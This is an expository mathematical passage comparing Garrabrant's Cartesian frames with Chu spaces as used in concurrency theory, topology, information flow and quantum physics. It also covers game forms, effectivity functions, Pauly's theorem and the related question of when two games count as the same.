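Garrabrant and colleagues end their 2021 paper by noting a "deep connection" between frames and linear logic, and suggest investigating whether it could help in studying frames. The most direct benefit comes from soundness, which gives us morphisms without any calculation. For instance, we can prove in linear logic that C ⊸ D and D ⊸ K together imply C ⊸ K, so there is a morphism from (C ⊸ D) ⊗ (D ⊸ K) to C ⊸ K for any three frames C, D and K.

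Subagents are a harder test, because they are specific to the theory of frames. A reader of Garrabrant's 2020 posts suspected that they must have something to do with ⊸, and got close to the following answer. Linear logic proves that C ⊸ D and the negation of D together imply the negation of C. The corresponding morphism, from (C ⊸ D) ⊗ D* to C*, has the forward function

((*g*, *h*), *f*) ↦ *h*(*f*).

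C is a subagent of D exactly when, for each *e* in E, some interface translates some *f* into *e*. This is the same as saying that this forward function maps onto all of E.

Linear logic provides the morphism for any C and D, but the morphism's forward function reaches all of E only for some frames. When C is the two-road frame, the function reaches all of E if D is the three-road frame but not if D is the highway-only frame.

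## Other readings of the same matrix: concurrency, topology and information

Computer scientists, topologists and physicists also use Chu spaces. They define the matrices and morphisms as Garrabrant does, but their rows are events, points or physical states rather than options for an agent to choose among.

### Events and states

A concurrent process is one whose events needn't happen in a fixed order, such as a program running on several processors. Vaughan Pratt and Vineet Gupta began describing such processes with Chu spaces in 1992, according to *Preface* (de Paiva and Pratt, 2006), the introduction to a journal volume on Chu spaces. Gupta's 1994 thesis grew out of this work. The rows of the matrix are events and the columns are the states the process can be in. An entry is 1 if the event has happened in that state and 0 if it hasn't.

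Suppose Ana and Ben each have to cross a bridge:

| | Neither | Ana only | Ben only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has crossed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben has crossed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The process starts in "neither" and moves to other states by changing 0s to 1s, never the reverse. How the two crossings are related depends on which columns the matrix contains:

- With all four columns, the crossings are independent, and Ana and Ben can go in either order.
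- Without "Ben only", Ana's crossing has to precede Ben's.
- Without "both", the crossings conflict. The bridge might collapse behind the first person to cross it.
- Without "Ana only" and "Ben only", the crossings are synchronous, because neither person can have crossed without the other.

Deleting a column from a frame makes the agent stronger, but deleting one from a process puts a constraint on its events.

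### Crossing at the same time

Now suppose the bridge is sturdy but only wide enough for one person at a time. Ana and Ben can still cross in either order, so all four states can occur, and the matrix is the same as for a bridge they can cross side by side. Computer scientists call the narrow-bridge behaviour interleaving.

The two cases look alike because the matrix treats a crossing as instantaneous. Pratt (2003), in *Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time*, argues that this is often a poor assumption. If a company keeps its source code secret, a component may look like a single event to users and like many smaller events to the programmers who built it. He therefore adds a value for an event in progress. If we write 0 for before, ½ for during and 1 for after, the wide bridge has nine states:

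| | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ | *s*₈ | *s*₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana crosses | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben crosses | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The narrow bridge has the same states except for *s*₅, in which both people are on the bridge. If we picture the states as parts of a square, the four with nobody on the bridge are its corners, the four with one person on it are its sides, and *s*₅ is its interior. Pratt gives a similar example with three children taking turns on two ponies. Of the 3³ = 27 states, only the one with all three children riding is impossible, so the process is the surface of a cube. With only the values 0 and 1, the matrix would have the same eight columns whether there were one, two or three ponies.

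The extra value also lets us describe one-sided conflicts. Suppose Ana's crossing damages the bridge so that Ben can't be on it afterwards, but Ben's crossing does no damage. We delete *s*₈, in which Ana has finished and Ben is on the bridge. Both can still get across if Ben goes first.

Pratt proves that two values aren't enough to distinguish interleaved, synchronous and independent events if each event has one row. In all three cases, both events can happen and the process is symmetric between them. So the matrix must contain the "neither" and "both" columns, and the two columns where only one event has happened must be either both present or both absent. This leaves two possible matrices for three kinds of behaviour.

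Giving each event two rows, one for its start and one for its end, doesn't avoid this. An event can't end before it starts, so only three of the four combinations are possible, and they are again before, during and after. *Sculptures in Concurrency* (2018) translates between Chu spaces and structures that record starts and ends in this way. We could instead use different rows for Ana's crossing depending on whether she goes first. Then the process ends in a different state for each order, even if the order no longer matters, and we need labels to mark both rows as the same crossing. Pratt accepts that two values are enough for anyone willing to treat independent events as synchronous.

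### Cancelled events

The timing of a decision can also matter. Suppose that once Ana has crossed, either Ben or Carol will follow her, but not both. They could make that choice before Ana sets off or after she has crossed. With entries in the order Ana, Ben, Carol, the states are 000, 100, 110 and 101 in both cases. Adding ½ doesn't distinguish the cases, because it adds the same states to both.

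Pratt's fourth value, ×, means that the event will never happen. Leaving out ½ for brevity, we now get different states:

| When they decide | States |
|---|---|
| After Ana has crossed | 000, 100, 11×, 1×1 |
| Before Ana sets off | 000, 10×, 11×, 1×0, 1×1 |

In the state 100, Ana has crossed and either of the others might still follow, so they can't have decided yet. A Cartesian frame instead represents a late decision with extra rows, such as the two policies that the umbrella's owner gains by looking out of the window.

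The value × also makes it easy to recognize when a process has finished, since every entry in the column is then 1 or ×. But × can only record decisions about which events happen. If Ben and Carol will both cross and only have to decide who goes first, neither crossing is cancelled, so the matrix is the same whether they decide early or late.

### Transposing a process

Pratt regards events and states as mirror images. An idealized event changes what has happened without taking any time, and an idealized state lasts for some time without anything changing. A row of the matrix gives the states in which one event has happened, so the rows together form a schedule. A column gives the progress of every event at one moment, so the columns together form an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state. Transposing the matrix exchanges these two descriptions of the process. Transposing the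 driver's frame is much less natural, because it makes the weather the agent.

### Points and open sets

A topological space is a set of points with a collection of subsets called open sets. The empty set and the whole space must be open, and so must the union of any collection of open sets and the intersection of any two. On the number line, the open sets are the intervals without their endpoints, and unions of these. A function between spaces is continuous if, for every open set U in the target, the points it sends into U form an open set in the source. For functions from numbers to numbers, this matches the informal idea of a graph without jumps.

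To turn a topological space into a Chu space over {0, 1}, we give each point a row and each open set a column, and enter 1 if the point is in the set and 0 if it isn't. A morphism (*g*, *h*) from a space X to a space Y then sends points of X to points of Y, and open sets of Y to open sets of X. The condition on morphisms becomes:

*g*(*x*) is in U exactly when *x* is in *h*(U).

So *h*(U) must be the set of points that *g* sends into U. Since *h*(U) is a column of the first matrix, this set is open, so *g* is continuous. Conversely, if *g* is continuous, we can define *h*(U) as this set and get a morphism. There is only one possible *h* for each *g*, so the morphisms are exactly the continuous functions.

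Some of the two-valued bridge matrices are topological spaces. If the crossings are independent, every set of events is open. If Ana has to go first, the open sets are the empty set, {Ana} and {Ana, Ben}. Swapping Ana and Ben isn't continuous in this space, because the preimage of {Ana} is {Ben}, which isn't open. If the crossings conflict, {Ana} and {Ben} are both columns but their union isn't, so the matrix is a Chu space but not a topological space. *The notion of Chu space* (Pratt, 1997) describes Chu spaces as topological spaces without the rules about unions and intersections, and with any number of degrees of membership.

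### Groups, graphs and the number of values

We can describe graphs and groups by relations instead of open sets. A relation of arity *n* holds for some lists of *n* elements and not for others. For example, "is a parent of" has arity 2, and *x* + *y* = *z* has arity 3. A homomorphism is a function that preserves the relations, so whenever a relation holds for a list of elements, it also holds for their images.

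Pratt proved in 1993 that we can represent all structures whose relations have total arity *n* as Chu spaces over 2*ⁿ* values. The rows are the elements of the structure, and the forward functions of the morphisms are exactly the homomorphisms. A group needs one relation of arity 3, its multiplication table, so eight values are enough for all groups.

Pratt (1998), in *Altavista and Chu spaces*, explains that this kind of representation lists the ways in which things can "dissociate" instead of the ways in which they associate. For a single binary relation R, each column marks every element red, blue, both or neither, so there are four possible entries. We include a column if, whenever R(*a*, *b*) holds, *a* has a red mark or *b* has a blue one. Suppose the elements are Ana and Ben, and the relation holds only from Ana to Ben. Of the 16 ways to mark them, we exclude the four in which Ana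 has no red mark and Ben has no blue one, which leaves 12 columns.

Suppose a function *g* preserves R. For any column of the target, we give each element *a* of the source the marks that *g*(*a*) has in that column. If R(*a*, *b*) holds, then R(*g*(*a*), *g*(*b*)) holds, so *g*(*a*) has a red mark or *g*(*b*) has a blue one. This marking is therefore a column of the source, which means *g* belongs to a morphism.

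Now suppose *g* doesn't preserve R, so R(*a*, *b*) holds for some *a* and *b* but R(*g*(*a*), *g*(*b*)) doesn't. Consider the target column that gives a red mark to everything except *g*(*a*) and a blue mark to everything except *g*(*b*). Only the pair *g*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) could rule out this column, and R doesn't hold for them, so the column is in the target's matrix. The matching source column gives each *x* the marks of *g*(*x*), which leaves *a* without red and *b* without blue. The source's matrix excludes that column because R(*a*, *b*) holds, so *g* isn't part of any morphism. A relation of arity *n* needs *n* colours, so each entry has 2*ⁿ* possible values.

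Using 2*ⁿ* values is always enough, but it may be more than necessary. The addition and multiplication tables of a ring have a total arity of 6, which would give 64 values, but Pratt's *The Stone Gamut* (1995) represents rings with at most 16. Most Chu spaces over 2*ⁿ* values don't represent any such structure. According to the mailing-list post *Golden Age/FOM plans*, the structures are spread "exceedingly sparsely" among them.

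Pratt's theorem implies that if W has eight worlds, Chu(W) contains a copy of every group. These copies have no duplicate rows or columns, so listing all Cartesian frames, even up to biextensional equivalence, would require listing all groups.

The theorem does not by itself prove Garrabrant's conjecture that it is NP-complete to decide whether a morphism exists between two finite frames. Deciding whether a homomorphism exists between two graphs is known to be NP-complete, and we can turn graphs into frames. But a graph with *n* points becomes a matrix with at least 2*ⁿ* columns, since we can give every point a red mark and then choose the blue marks freely. Writing down the matrix therefore takes exponential time, and a proof of NP-completeness would require a conversion that takes only polynomial time.

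### Tokens, types and information

Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman rediscovered Chu spaces in their 1997 book *Information Flow*. The rows of their matrix are tokens (particular things) and the columns are types (ways of classifying things). They call the matrix a classification and a morphism an infomorphism.

For example, suppose one classification has thermometer readings as tokens and "below 0" and "below 10" as types. Another has rooms at particular moments as tokens and "freezing" and "cold" as types. The forward function sends each reading to the room and moment at which someone took it. The backward function sends "freezing" to "below 0" and "cold" to "below 10". This pair is an infomorphism if the thermometers are accurate enough that a room is freezing exactly when the reading taken there is below 0, and cold exactly when the reading is below 10.

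A general rule about rooms then gives a rule about readings. Since every freezing room is cold, every reading below 0 is also below 10. But a rule about readings applies only to rooms that somebody has measured. If nobody has measured a room between 0 and 10 degrees, every reading below 10 is also below 0, but there may still be cold rooms that aren't freezing.

Johan van Benthem (2000), in *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, worked out exactly which statements morphisms preserve. He considers first-order statements, which can talk about all rows or some rows, and about all columns or some columns, but not about sets of them. A *flow formula* is a first-order statement built only from these parts:

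- the entry for row *a* and column *e* is 1, or is 0;
- "and" and "or";
- "there is a row such that";
- "for every column".

If a flow formula is true of the source of a morphism, it is true of the target. The forward function maps a suitable row of the source to a suitable row of the target, and the backward function maps any column of the target to a column of the source, where we already know the formula holds. Van Benthem's theorem is the converse, that every first-order statement that morphisms always preserve from source to target is equivalent to a flow formula.

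For finite matrices, he also proves that a morphism from C to D exists exactly when every flow formula without free variables that is true of C is true of D. To construct the morphism, we match rows and columns one at a time, ensuring that every flow formula true of the matched items in C is also true of their counterparts in D. Suppose we get stuck on a row *a* of C. Then for each row *b* of D, there is a flow formula true of *a* and false of *b*. Joining these formulas with "and" gives a property that some row of C has and no row of D has. "There is a row with this property" is a flow formula true of C and false of D, which contradicts our assumption. The argument for columns is similar.

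Van Benthem uses two values, but the argument for finite matrices also works if the basic statements can name any world as an entry. This gives a simple way to show that no morphism exists between two frames. No morphism goes from the three-road frame to the two-road frame, because "some road gives 6 in every weather" is true only of the first. None goes from the two-road frame to the frame with snow, because "in every weather, some road gives something other than 0" is true of the two-road frame but not of the frame with snow.

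The theorem also explains why morphisms preserve what an agent can guarantee, but not what it can achieve only in some environments. "Some option guarantees that the world is in S" is a flow formula, but "Some road gives 7 in some weather" is not, because it requires a column to exist.

### States and questions in physics

Abramsky represents a quantum system as a Chu space whose entries are the probabilities of a "yes" for each state and question. He shows that the morphisms between these spaces are exactly the unitary and antiunitary maps, which physicists already use as the symmetries of quantum systems. These symmetries follow from the probabilities and the condition on morphisms, so he doesn't have to build them into the definition.

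He also asks how precise the probabilities must be. Replacing every probability strictly between 0 and 1 with a single value, "maybe", leaves the morphisms unchanged, but then merging "maybe" with either "yes" or "no" creates new ones. In Garrabrant's terms, both steps coarsen the set of worlds.

We can treat Abramsky's space as a frame over the interval from 0 to 1, but its entries would be odd possible worlds, because a state and a question determine only the probability of "yes", not the answer. If a world includes the answer, the environment option has to determine it.

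### What carries over to frames

Every theorem about the matrix also holds for Cartesian frames, but Garrabrant's posts and the 2021 paper don't appear to use Pratt's process models, his representation theorem, van Benthem's theorem or Abramsky's results on symmetries. Van Benthem's theorem looks the most useful of these, because Garrabrant's comparisons of agents depend on which morphisms exist.

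Results that depend on what the values mean are harder to transfer to Cartesian frames. Pratt's operation for running one process after another requires 0 to mean "not started" and 1 to mean "finished". A set of possible worlds has no such values, so the operation has no counterpart for frames in general.

Even when a theorem applies, it may not be about anything we care about. Between any two non-empty topological spaces, there are continuous functions in both directions, because we can send every point to the same place. If we read the spaces as frames, each agent is therefore at least as strong as the other, so comparing their strength doesn't distinguish the spaces. This happens only because neither agent can guarantee a 0 or a 1. The column for the empty set contains only 0s and the column for the whole space contains only 1s, so every row contains both values.

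The sum of two matrices also means different things in Cartesian frames and in concurrency. For Rebecca, the sum is a choice between chess and lunch. The two-valued matrix for independent crossings is the sum of a one-row matrix for Ana and a one-row matrix for Ben. Both can cross the bridge without anyone having to choose between their rows.

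## Game forms and effectivity functions

Game theorists study the same matrices and treat the rows as someone's possible choices. Each cell usually contains a payoff for every player. Social choice theorists, who study voting and other collective decisions, often leave out the payoffs so that they can describe a procedure without knowing what its users will want. A matrix without the payoffs is very nearly a Cartesian frame.

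### Game forms

A *game form* consists of a set of players, a non-empty set of strategies for each player, and a function that gives an outcome for every strategy profile, which is a choice of one strategy for each player. Allan Gibbard introduced the concept explicitly in 1973, as Miller (2007) notes in *Power in Game Forms*. Gibbard called a game form straightforward if each player, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is at least as good for them as any other, no matter what the others do. He proved that if a straightforward game form has three or more possible outcomes, one player is a dictator, who can bring about any of those outcomes alone. A straightforward game form with only two outcomes need not have a dictator. For example, when Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority vote whether to have a party, each does best by voting for what they want, and none of them can decide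 the outcome alone.

A two-player game form assigns an outcome to each pair of strategies. It becomes a Cartesian frame if we call one player the agent, the other the environment, and the outcomes possible worlds. Conversely, every Cartesian frame is a two-player game form unless the agent or the environment has no options, as in 0 and ⊤.

With more players, we get a frame for each coalition, where a coalition is any set of players. The agent's options are the joint strategies of the coalition's members, and the environment's options are the joint strategies of everyone else. A game form with *n* players therefore gives 2*ⁿ* frames, and swapping agent and environment in a coalition's frame gives the frame for the remaining players. The frame for all the players together is a single column, and the frame for the empty coalition is a single row. Here is the frame for Jack and Kate in the party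 vote:

| | Luke votes for | Luke votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote for | party | party |
| Only Jack votes for | party | no party |
| Only Kate votes for | party | no party |
| Neither votes for | no party | no party |

We couldn't recover this frame from Jack's and Kate's separate frames, whose tensor has six different columns. The problem doesn't arise for a game form, because defining one requires listing all the players and saying how their choices combine.

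### Guaranteeing a result and being able to secure it

A set of worlds S is *ensurable* in a frame (A, E, ·) if some row lies entirely within S, meaning there is an *a* in A such that *a* · *e* is in S for every *e* in E. Garrabrant calls S *preventable* if the agent can ensure that the world is outside S, and *controllable* if S is both ensurable and preventable. In the two-option umbrella frame, the agent can ensure {*ur*, *us*} by taking her umbrella and {*nr*, *ns*} by leaving it, so she controls whether she carries one. When we add the meteor, every row contains *m*, so she can't prevent any set that includes *m* or ensure any set that doesn't, and therefore she controls nothing.

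An *effectivity function* lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes that the coalition can guarantee. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced these functions in 1982, and Joseph Abdou and Hans Keiding later wrote a book about them. In the party vote, Jack alone can guarantee only the trivial set {party, no party}. Any two of the friends can guarantee {party}, and they can also guarantee {no party}.

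"Can guarantee" is one of two standard ways to define a coalition's power. Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, gives both:

- A coalition is α-effective for S if it has a joint strategy that leads to S whatever the others do.
- A coalition is β-effective for S if, for every joint strategy of the others, it has a reply that leads to S.

The first is ensurability in the coalition's frame. The second means that the others can't prevent S, since none of their joint strategies keeps the world outside S. For the party vote, the two definitions agree. For the coin-matching game, whose rows are *w*₁, *w*₀ for heads and *w*₀, *w*₁ for tails, they don't. Both rows contain both worlds, so the agent can guarantee only {*w*₀, *w*₁}. But against either column she has one reply that leads to *w*₁ and another that leads to *w*₀. The environment is in the same position:

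| | Agent | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Can guarantee | {*w*₀, *w*₁} | {*w*₀, *w*₁} |
| The other side can't prevent | {*w*₀}, {*w*₁}, {*w*₀, *w*₁} | {*w*₀}, {*w*₁}, {*w*₀, *w*₁} |

Either player would always win if they could see the other's coin before choosing. They can't both choose second, so we can't combine powers from the lower row as we can combine guarantees.

The lower row follows from what both sides can guarantee, because the environment can prevent S exactly when it can guarantee the set of all worlds outside S. But a gap between the rows can indicate what the agent knows when she chooses. The umbrella's owner can't guarantee {*ur*, *ns*}, in which she carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, although neither kind of weather prevents it. If she looks out of the window first, she can guarantee it. In general, an agent who sees the environment's option before choosing can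 guarantee exactly those sets that the environment couldn't prevent when she chose without seeing it.

A game has perfect information if the players take turns and see every move. *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, 2018) explains that if one player in a two-player game of this kind can't guarantee S, the other can guarantee that the outcome is outside S. This property, called determinacy, makes the two rows of the table the same. So neither the coin-matching game nor the two-option umbrella frame can come from a game with perfect information. Garrabrant wants to recover facts about timing and information from the matrix alone, and effectivity functions provide a test. But passing the test doesn't show that an agent had perfect information. The umbrella's owner also passes if she leaves a note for her assistant and never learns about the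 weather.

### Pauly's theorem and its correction

We can compute an effectivity function from any game form. Suppose we start instead with a list of sets for each coalition and ask whether any game form gives those lists. The logician Marc Pauly proposed five conditions:

- If a coalition can guarantee S, it can guarantee every larger set.
- Every coalition can guarantee W, the set of all outcomes.
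- No coalition can guarantee the empty set.
- If two coalitions with no members in common can guarantee S and T, then together they can guarantee the outcomes that S and T share.
- If the empty coalition can't guarantee that the outcome is outside S, then all the players together can guarantee S.

The empty coalition can guarantee only what will happen no matter what anyone does. The last condition therefore means that all the players together can bring about S unless S is certain to fail.

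Every game form satisfies these conditions, though frames with an empty side don't. Pauly's theorem was the converse, that any lists satisfying the five conditions come from a game form. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini showed in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* that the converse is false when there are infinitely many outcomes.

Their counterexample has one player, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can guarantee any infinite set of numbers but no finite one. The empty coalition can guarantee any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. All five conditions hold. The fourth, for example, holds because an infinite set stays infinite when we remove finitely many numbers from it. But no game form gives these lists, because in a game form with one player each strategy leads to a single number *n*, so the player can guarantee the finite set {*n*}.

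Pauly's proof constructs a game form from the lists. Each player's strategy has three parts: a choice of a guaranteed set for every coalition the player belongs to, a number, and a rule for picking one outcome from any non-empty set. The construction groups players who agree on their choices and intersects the groups' sets. The players' numbers then determine whose rule is used to pick an outcome from the intersection. If the members of a coalition agree on a guaranteed set S, the outcome is in S whatever the others do. But the empty coalition has no members to choose its sets, so the outcome can fall outside them.

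Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding the condition that whenever all the players together can guarantee S, they can guarantee some single outcome in S. They also change the construction so that the players' rules can pick only outcomes that all the players together can guarantee. The extra condition always holds when there are finitely many outcomes, so Pauly's theorem is correct in that case.

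They also show that adding one player, a "decider", is enough to realize any lists that satisfy the original five conditions, without changing what any non-empty coalition of the original players can guarantee. In the counterexample, the original player names an infinite set and the decider picks a number from it. This is a two-player game form, so it is also a Cartesian frame, with the decider as the environment. A frame would need a decider anyway, because the environment option has to include whatever the agent leaves open.

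### Morphisms preserve guarantees

Let (*g*, *h*) be a morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), so that *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *a* · *h*(*f*) for all *a* ∈ A and *f* ∈ F. Every world in the row of *g*(*a*) also appears in the row of *a*, so every set ensurable in C is ensurable in D.

The environment's guarantees carry over in the opposite direction, from D to C. If *f* guarantees S in D whatever D's agent does, then *a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* is in S for every *a*, so *h*(*f*) guarantees S in C. The environment therefore can't prevent anything in D that it can't prevent in C.

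The converse would be a convenient way to compare frames. To find out whether there is a morphism from C to D, we would only have to check that D's agent can guarantee at least as much as C's and that D's environment can guarantee no more than C's. This doesn't work. Consider a game in which the agent and the other player each name a number from 1 to 3, and the agent wins if the numbers match. With *w*₁ for a win and *w*₀ for a loss, we get this frame:

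| | Other names 1 | Other names 2 | Other names 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 1 | *w*₁ | *w*₀ | *w*₀ |
| Name 2 | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₀ |
| Name 3 | *w*₀ | *w*₀ | *w*₁ |

Every row and every column contains both worlds, as in the coin-matching game. So in both games, each side can guarantee only {*w*₀, *w*₁}, and neither side can prevent the other from securing either world.

There is nevertheless no morphism from the coin game to the number game. The forward function would send heads and tails to at most two numbers, leaving out some number *f*. Both of those numbers lose when the other player names *f*, so the backward function would have to send *f* to a column of the coin game in which heads and tails both lose, and there is no such column.

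There is no morphism in the other direction either. Both matrices are symmetric, so each frame is its own dual up to relabelling. A morphism from the number game to the coin game would therefore give one from the coin game to the number game, which we have just ruled out.

Van Benthem's flow formulas, the first-order statements that morphisms preserve, can express relations between rows. Statements about guarantees can't, because they mention only one row at a time. For example, the flow formula "There are two options such that, in every column, at least one of them wins" is true of the coin game and false of the number game.

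### What the effectivity function discards

We can describe the lost information exactly by changing the definition of a morphism. Let the backward function depend on the agent's option as well as on the environment's, so that *h* goes from A × F to E and the condition becomes

*g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *a* · *h*(*a*, *f*).

Such a pair of functions exists exactly when every set ensurable in C is also ensurable in D. The earlier proof still shows that the pair's existence implies this condition. For the converse, take any *a* in A. The set of worlds in its row is ensurable in C, so it is also ensurable in D. Let *g*(*a*) be an option for D's agent that ensures this set. For each *f*, the world *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* then appears in the row of *a*, and we let *h*(*a*, *f*) be a column in which it appears.

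Such pairs exist in both directions between the coin game and the number game. For example, suppose we send heads to 1 and tails to 2, and the other player names 3. The agent loses with either number. If she chose heads, we translate 3 into "other shows tails", and if she chose tails, we translate it into "other shows heads". A morphism has to translate 3 into the same column whichever she chose.

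So an effectivity function discards the connection between what happens under one option and what would have happened under another. An agent who loses the coin game would have won with her other option, but an agent who loses the number game can't be sure which of the other two numbers would have won. A frame keeps this connection because each environment option specifies a result for everything the agent might do.

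De Paiva's original Dialectica categories loosen the backward function in the same way, with an inequality in place of the equation. This explains why, in the result of Bloomfield and colleagues, little about a matrix of 0s and 1s matters beyond whether the agent can guarantee a 1.

### When are two games the same?

Johan van Benthem approached the same loss of information from the side of logic, in a 1999 report called *When are Two Games the Same?* and in *Extensive Games as Process Models* (2001). His example has two players, A and E, and three outcomes, *p*, *q* and *r*. In the first game, A moves first and either ends the game with *p* or lets E choose between *q* and *r*. In the second, E moves first, and then A chooses between *p* and *q* if E went left, or between *p* and *r* if E went right. With A as the agent, the second game gives this frame:

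| | E goes left | E goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose *p* | *p* | *p* |
| *p* on the left, *r* on the right | *p* | *r* |
| *q* on the left, *p* on the right | *q* | *p* |
| Never choose *p* | *q* | *r* |

The first game gives only the top and bottom rows. In both games, A can guarantee {*p*} and {*q*, *r*}, and E can guarantee {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, *r*}. The middle rows add nothing to A's guarantees, because the sets they guarantee contain *p*, and A can already guarantee {*p*}. The games therefore give each player the same guarantees, but they differ in who moves when and with what choices.

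Van Benthem doesn't think that either answer is the only correct one. Equality of guarantees corresponds to the logical law that "*p* and (*q* or *r*)" is equivalent to "(*p* and *q*) or (*p* and *r*)". We can evaluate each side of the law by playing a game in which A chooses at each "and" and E chooses at each "or", and this gives the two games. For the finer comparison he uses bisimulation, which matches positions in one game with positions in the other so that every move from a position has a counterpart from the matching position.

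Cartesian frames lie between these two levels. They omit the order of moves, but they distinguish the two games. A morphism from the first to the second keeps both of A's options, but there is none from the second to the first. The difference matters to A if E isn't an opponent. Suppose A likes *r* best and *q* least, and E goes left or right at random. In the second game, A can get *p* on the left and *r* on the right. This is never worse than either option in the first game and is sometimes better.

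Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist later added a level based on *basic powers*. A basic power of a player is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible under one of the player's strategies. In a frame, the agent's basic powers are the sets of worlds in each row, without the larger sets that an effectivity function adds. In the first game, A's basic powers are {*p*} and {*q*, *r*}. In the second, they also include {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, *r*}, because A can limit the result to either pair and let E decide between the two outcomes.

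Their main theorem describes which lists of sets can be basic powers. In terms of frames, two lists are the row sets and column sets of some frame with at least one option on each side exactly when three conditions hold:

- neither list is empty;
- every set in one list shares a world with every set in the other;
- every world in a set on one list also belongs to some set on the other.

These conditions are necessary because any row and column share the world in the cell where they meet, and each world in a row is also in some column.

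To show that these conditions are sufficient, van Benthem and colleagues build a game. A picks a set X from the first list, a world *x* in X, and a bit, 0 or 1. Without seeing A's choices, E picks a set Y from the second list, a bit, and a rule that selects a world in both X and Y for each choice A could have made. If the bits match and *x* is in Y, the rule must select *x*. Otherwise, it can select any world in both sets.

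Suppose A has chosen X, and let *y* be any world in X. Some set Y contains *y*, so E can choose Y, a bit that doesn't match A's, and a rule that selects *y*. Every world in X is therefore possible, and no others are. Now suppose E has chosen Y, and let *y* be any world in Y. Some X contains *y*, and A can name X, *y* and the same bit as E, which forces the rule to select *y*. The frame therefore has exactly the required row and column sets.

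Basic powers still don't determine the frame. The coin game and the number game have the same basic powers, since {*w*₀, *w*₁} is the only row set and the only column set in both. To turn a frame into an effectivity function, we first replace each row with its set of worlds, which loses the connections between rows. We then add all the larger sets, so we can no longer tell which sets came from rows.

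### Control without observation

Of Garrabrant's two main notions, control is a matter of effectivity functions and observation isn't. Whether an agent controls S depends only on which sets she can guarantee. To see that observation depends on more, suppose the umbrella's owner has a coat that keeps her dry in any rain, while her umbrella fails in wind. In the sun, she can wear a hat or go without:

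| | Still rain | Windy rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat if rainy, hat if sunny | dry | dry | hat |
| Coat if rainy, no hat if sunny | dry | dry | no hat |
| Umbrella if rainy, hat if sunny | dry | wet | hat |
| Umbrella if rainy, no hat if sunny | dry | wet | no hat |

The worlds "dry" and "wet" are the rainy ones. She can observe whether it rains, because the rows combine every way of dressing for rain with every way of dressing for sun. If we delete the last row, she can no longer observe this, because no remaining option matches the third row in rain and the second in sun.

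However, her guarantees stay the same. The last row guaranteed {dry, wet, no hat}, but the second row guarantees the smaller set {dry, no hat}, and therefore the larger set too. The environment's guarantees don't change either, because each column contains the same set of worlds as before. The two frames therefore have the same effectivity function, although the agent can observe the rain in only one of them.

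### Vannucci's Chu spaces

The economist Stefano Vannucci connected game forms with Chu spaces well before Garrabrant's posts. In *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces* (2004), he argues that virtually all the formats game theorists use can be presented as Chu spaces. He followed it with a journal article, *Game Formats as Chu Spaces*, in 2007. Abramsky later listed game theory among the proposed applications of Chu spaces.

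Vannucci's matrices aren't Cartesian frames, though. In the 2024 version, the rows for a game form are strategy profiles, the columns are outcomes, and an entry is 1 if the profile leads to the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The coin-matching game becomes this matrix:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 0 |

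The matrix doesn't separate one player's choice from the other's. In a game where the first player decides whether she wins and the second player's coin makes no difference, two of the four profiles lead to a win and two to a loss, just as in the coin game. We can therefore match the profiles of the two games one to one without changing any outcome, so the games are isomorphic under Vannucci's definition of a morphism. Yet the first player is a dictator in one and can guarantee nothing useful in the other. In Chu(W), there isn't even a morphism from the dictator's frame to the coin game, because it would have to preserve her guaranteed win.

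Vannucci also treats effectivity functions and games with a sequence of moves. For effectivity functions, the rows are coalitions and each column is a possible list of guaranteed sets. For games with a sequence of moves, the rows are complete plays. He explains that the formats differ in how much they specify. The least detailed specifies only who can do what, the next adds how, and the most detailed adds when. This usefully puts all the formats into one mathematical language, but comparing agents is a different project. Vannucci says that the 2007 article included only identity morphisms for every format except effectivity functions.

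Lafont and Streicher's games of 1991 are a closer precedent, since each of them is a Cartesian frame.

### Is a Cartesian frame only a new name?

One can easily argue that Garrabrant renamed something familiar, since his object is a two-player game form, his ensurable sets are an effectivity function, and his morphisms are those of Chu spaces. In one place, Garrabrant and his co-authors also overstate how much their work differs from earlier work. They contrast their approach to groups with social choice theory because theirs deals with actions instead of preferences and allows a group to have different options from its members. The contrast is fair for their example, Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences, but effectivity functions also leave out preferences and give each coalition its own powers.

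Garrabrant wrote in his opening post that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces and that, viewed as matrices, they look much like the normal form of a game. He gave them a new name because he interprets them as descriptions of agency, which he said draws attention to different mathematical questions.

Game theorists already study what an agent can force to happen, and they have better results about it than the work on Cartesian frames does, including the corrected version of Pauly's theorem. But effectivity functions can't express what an agent can observe. The matrix of a game form contains the information needed to work this out, though a game theorist would normally start with a description of who sees which moves and derive the matrix from it. Garrabrant tries to recover the description from the matrix.

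Subagents also differ from coalitions. A game form comes with a list of players, and a coalition is a subset of that list. Garrabrant starts with the possible worlds and compares frames whose agents need not come from a common list. For example, a student who has decided not to cheat is a subagent of her earlier self, who still had that option. The two aren't members of a coalition, since only one of them acts at a time.

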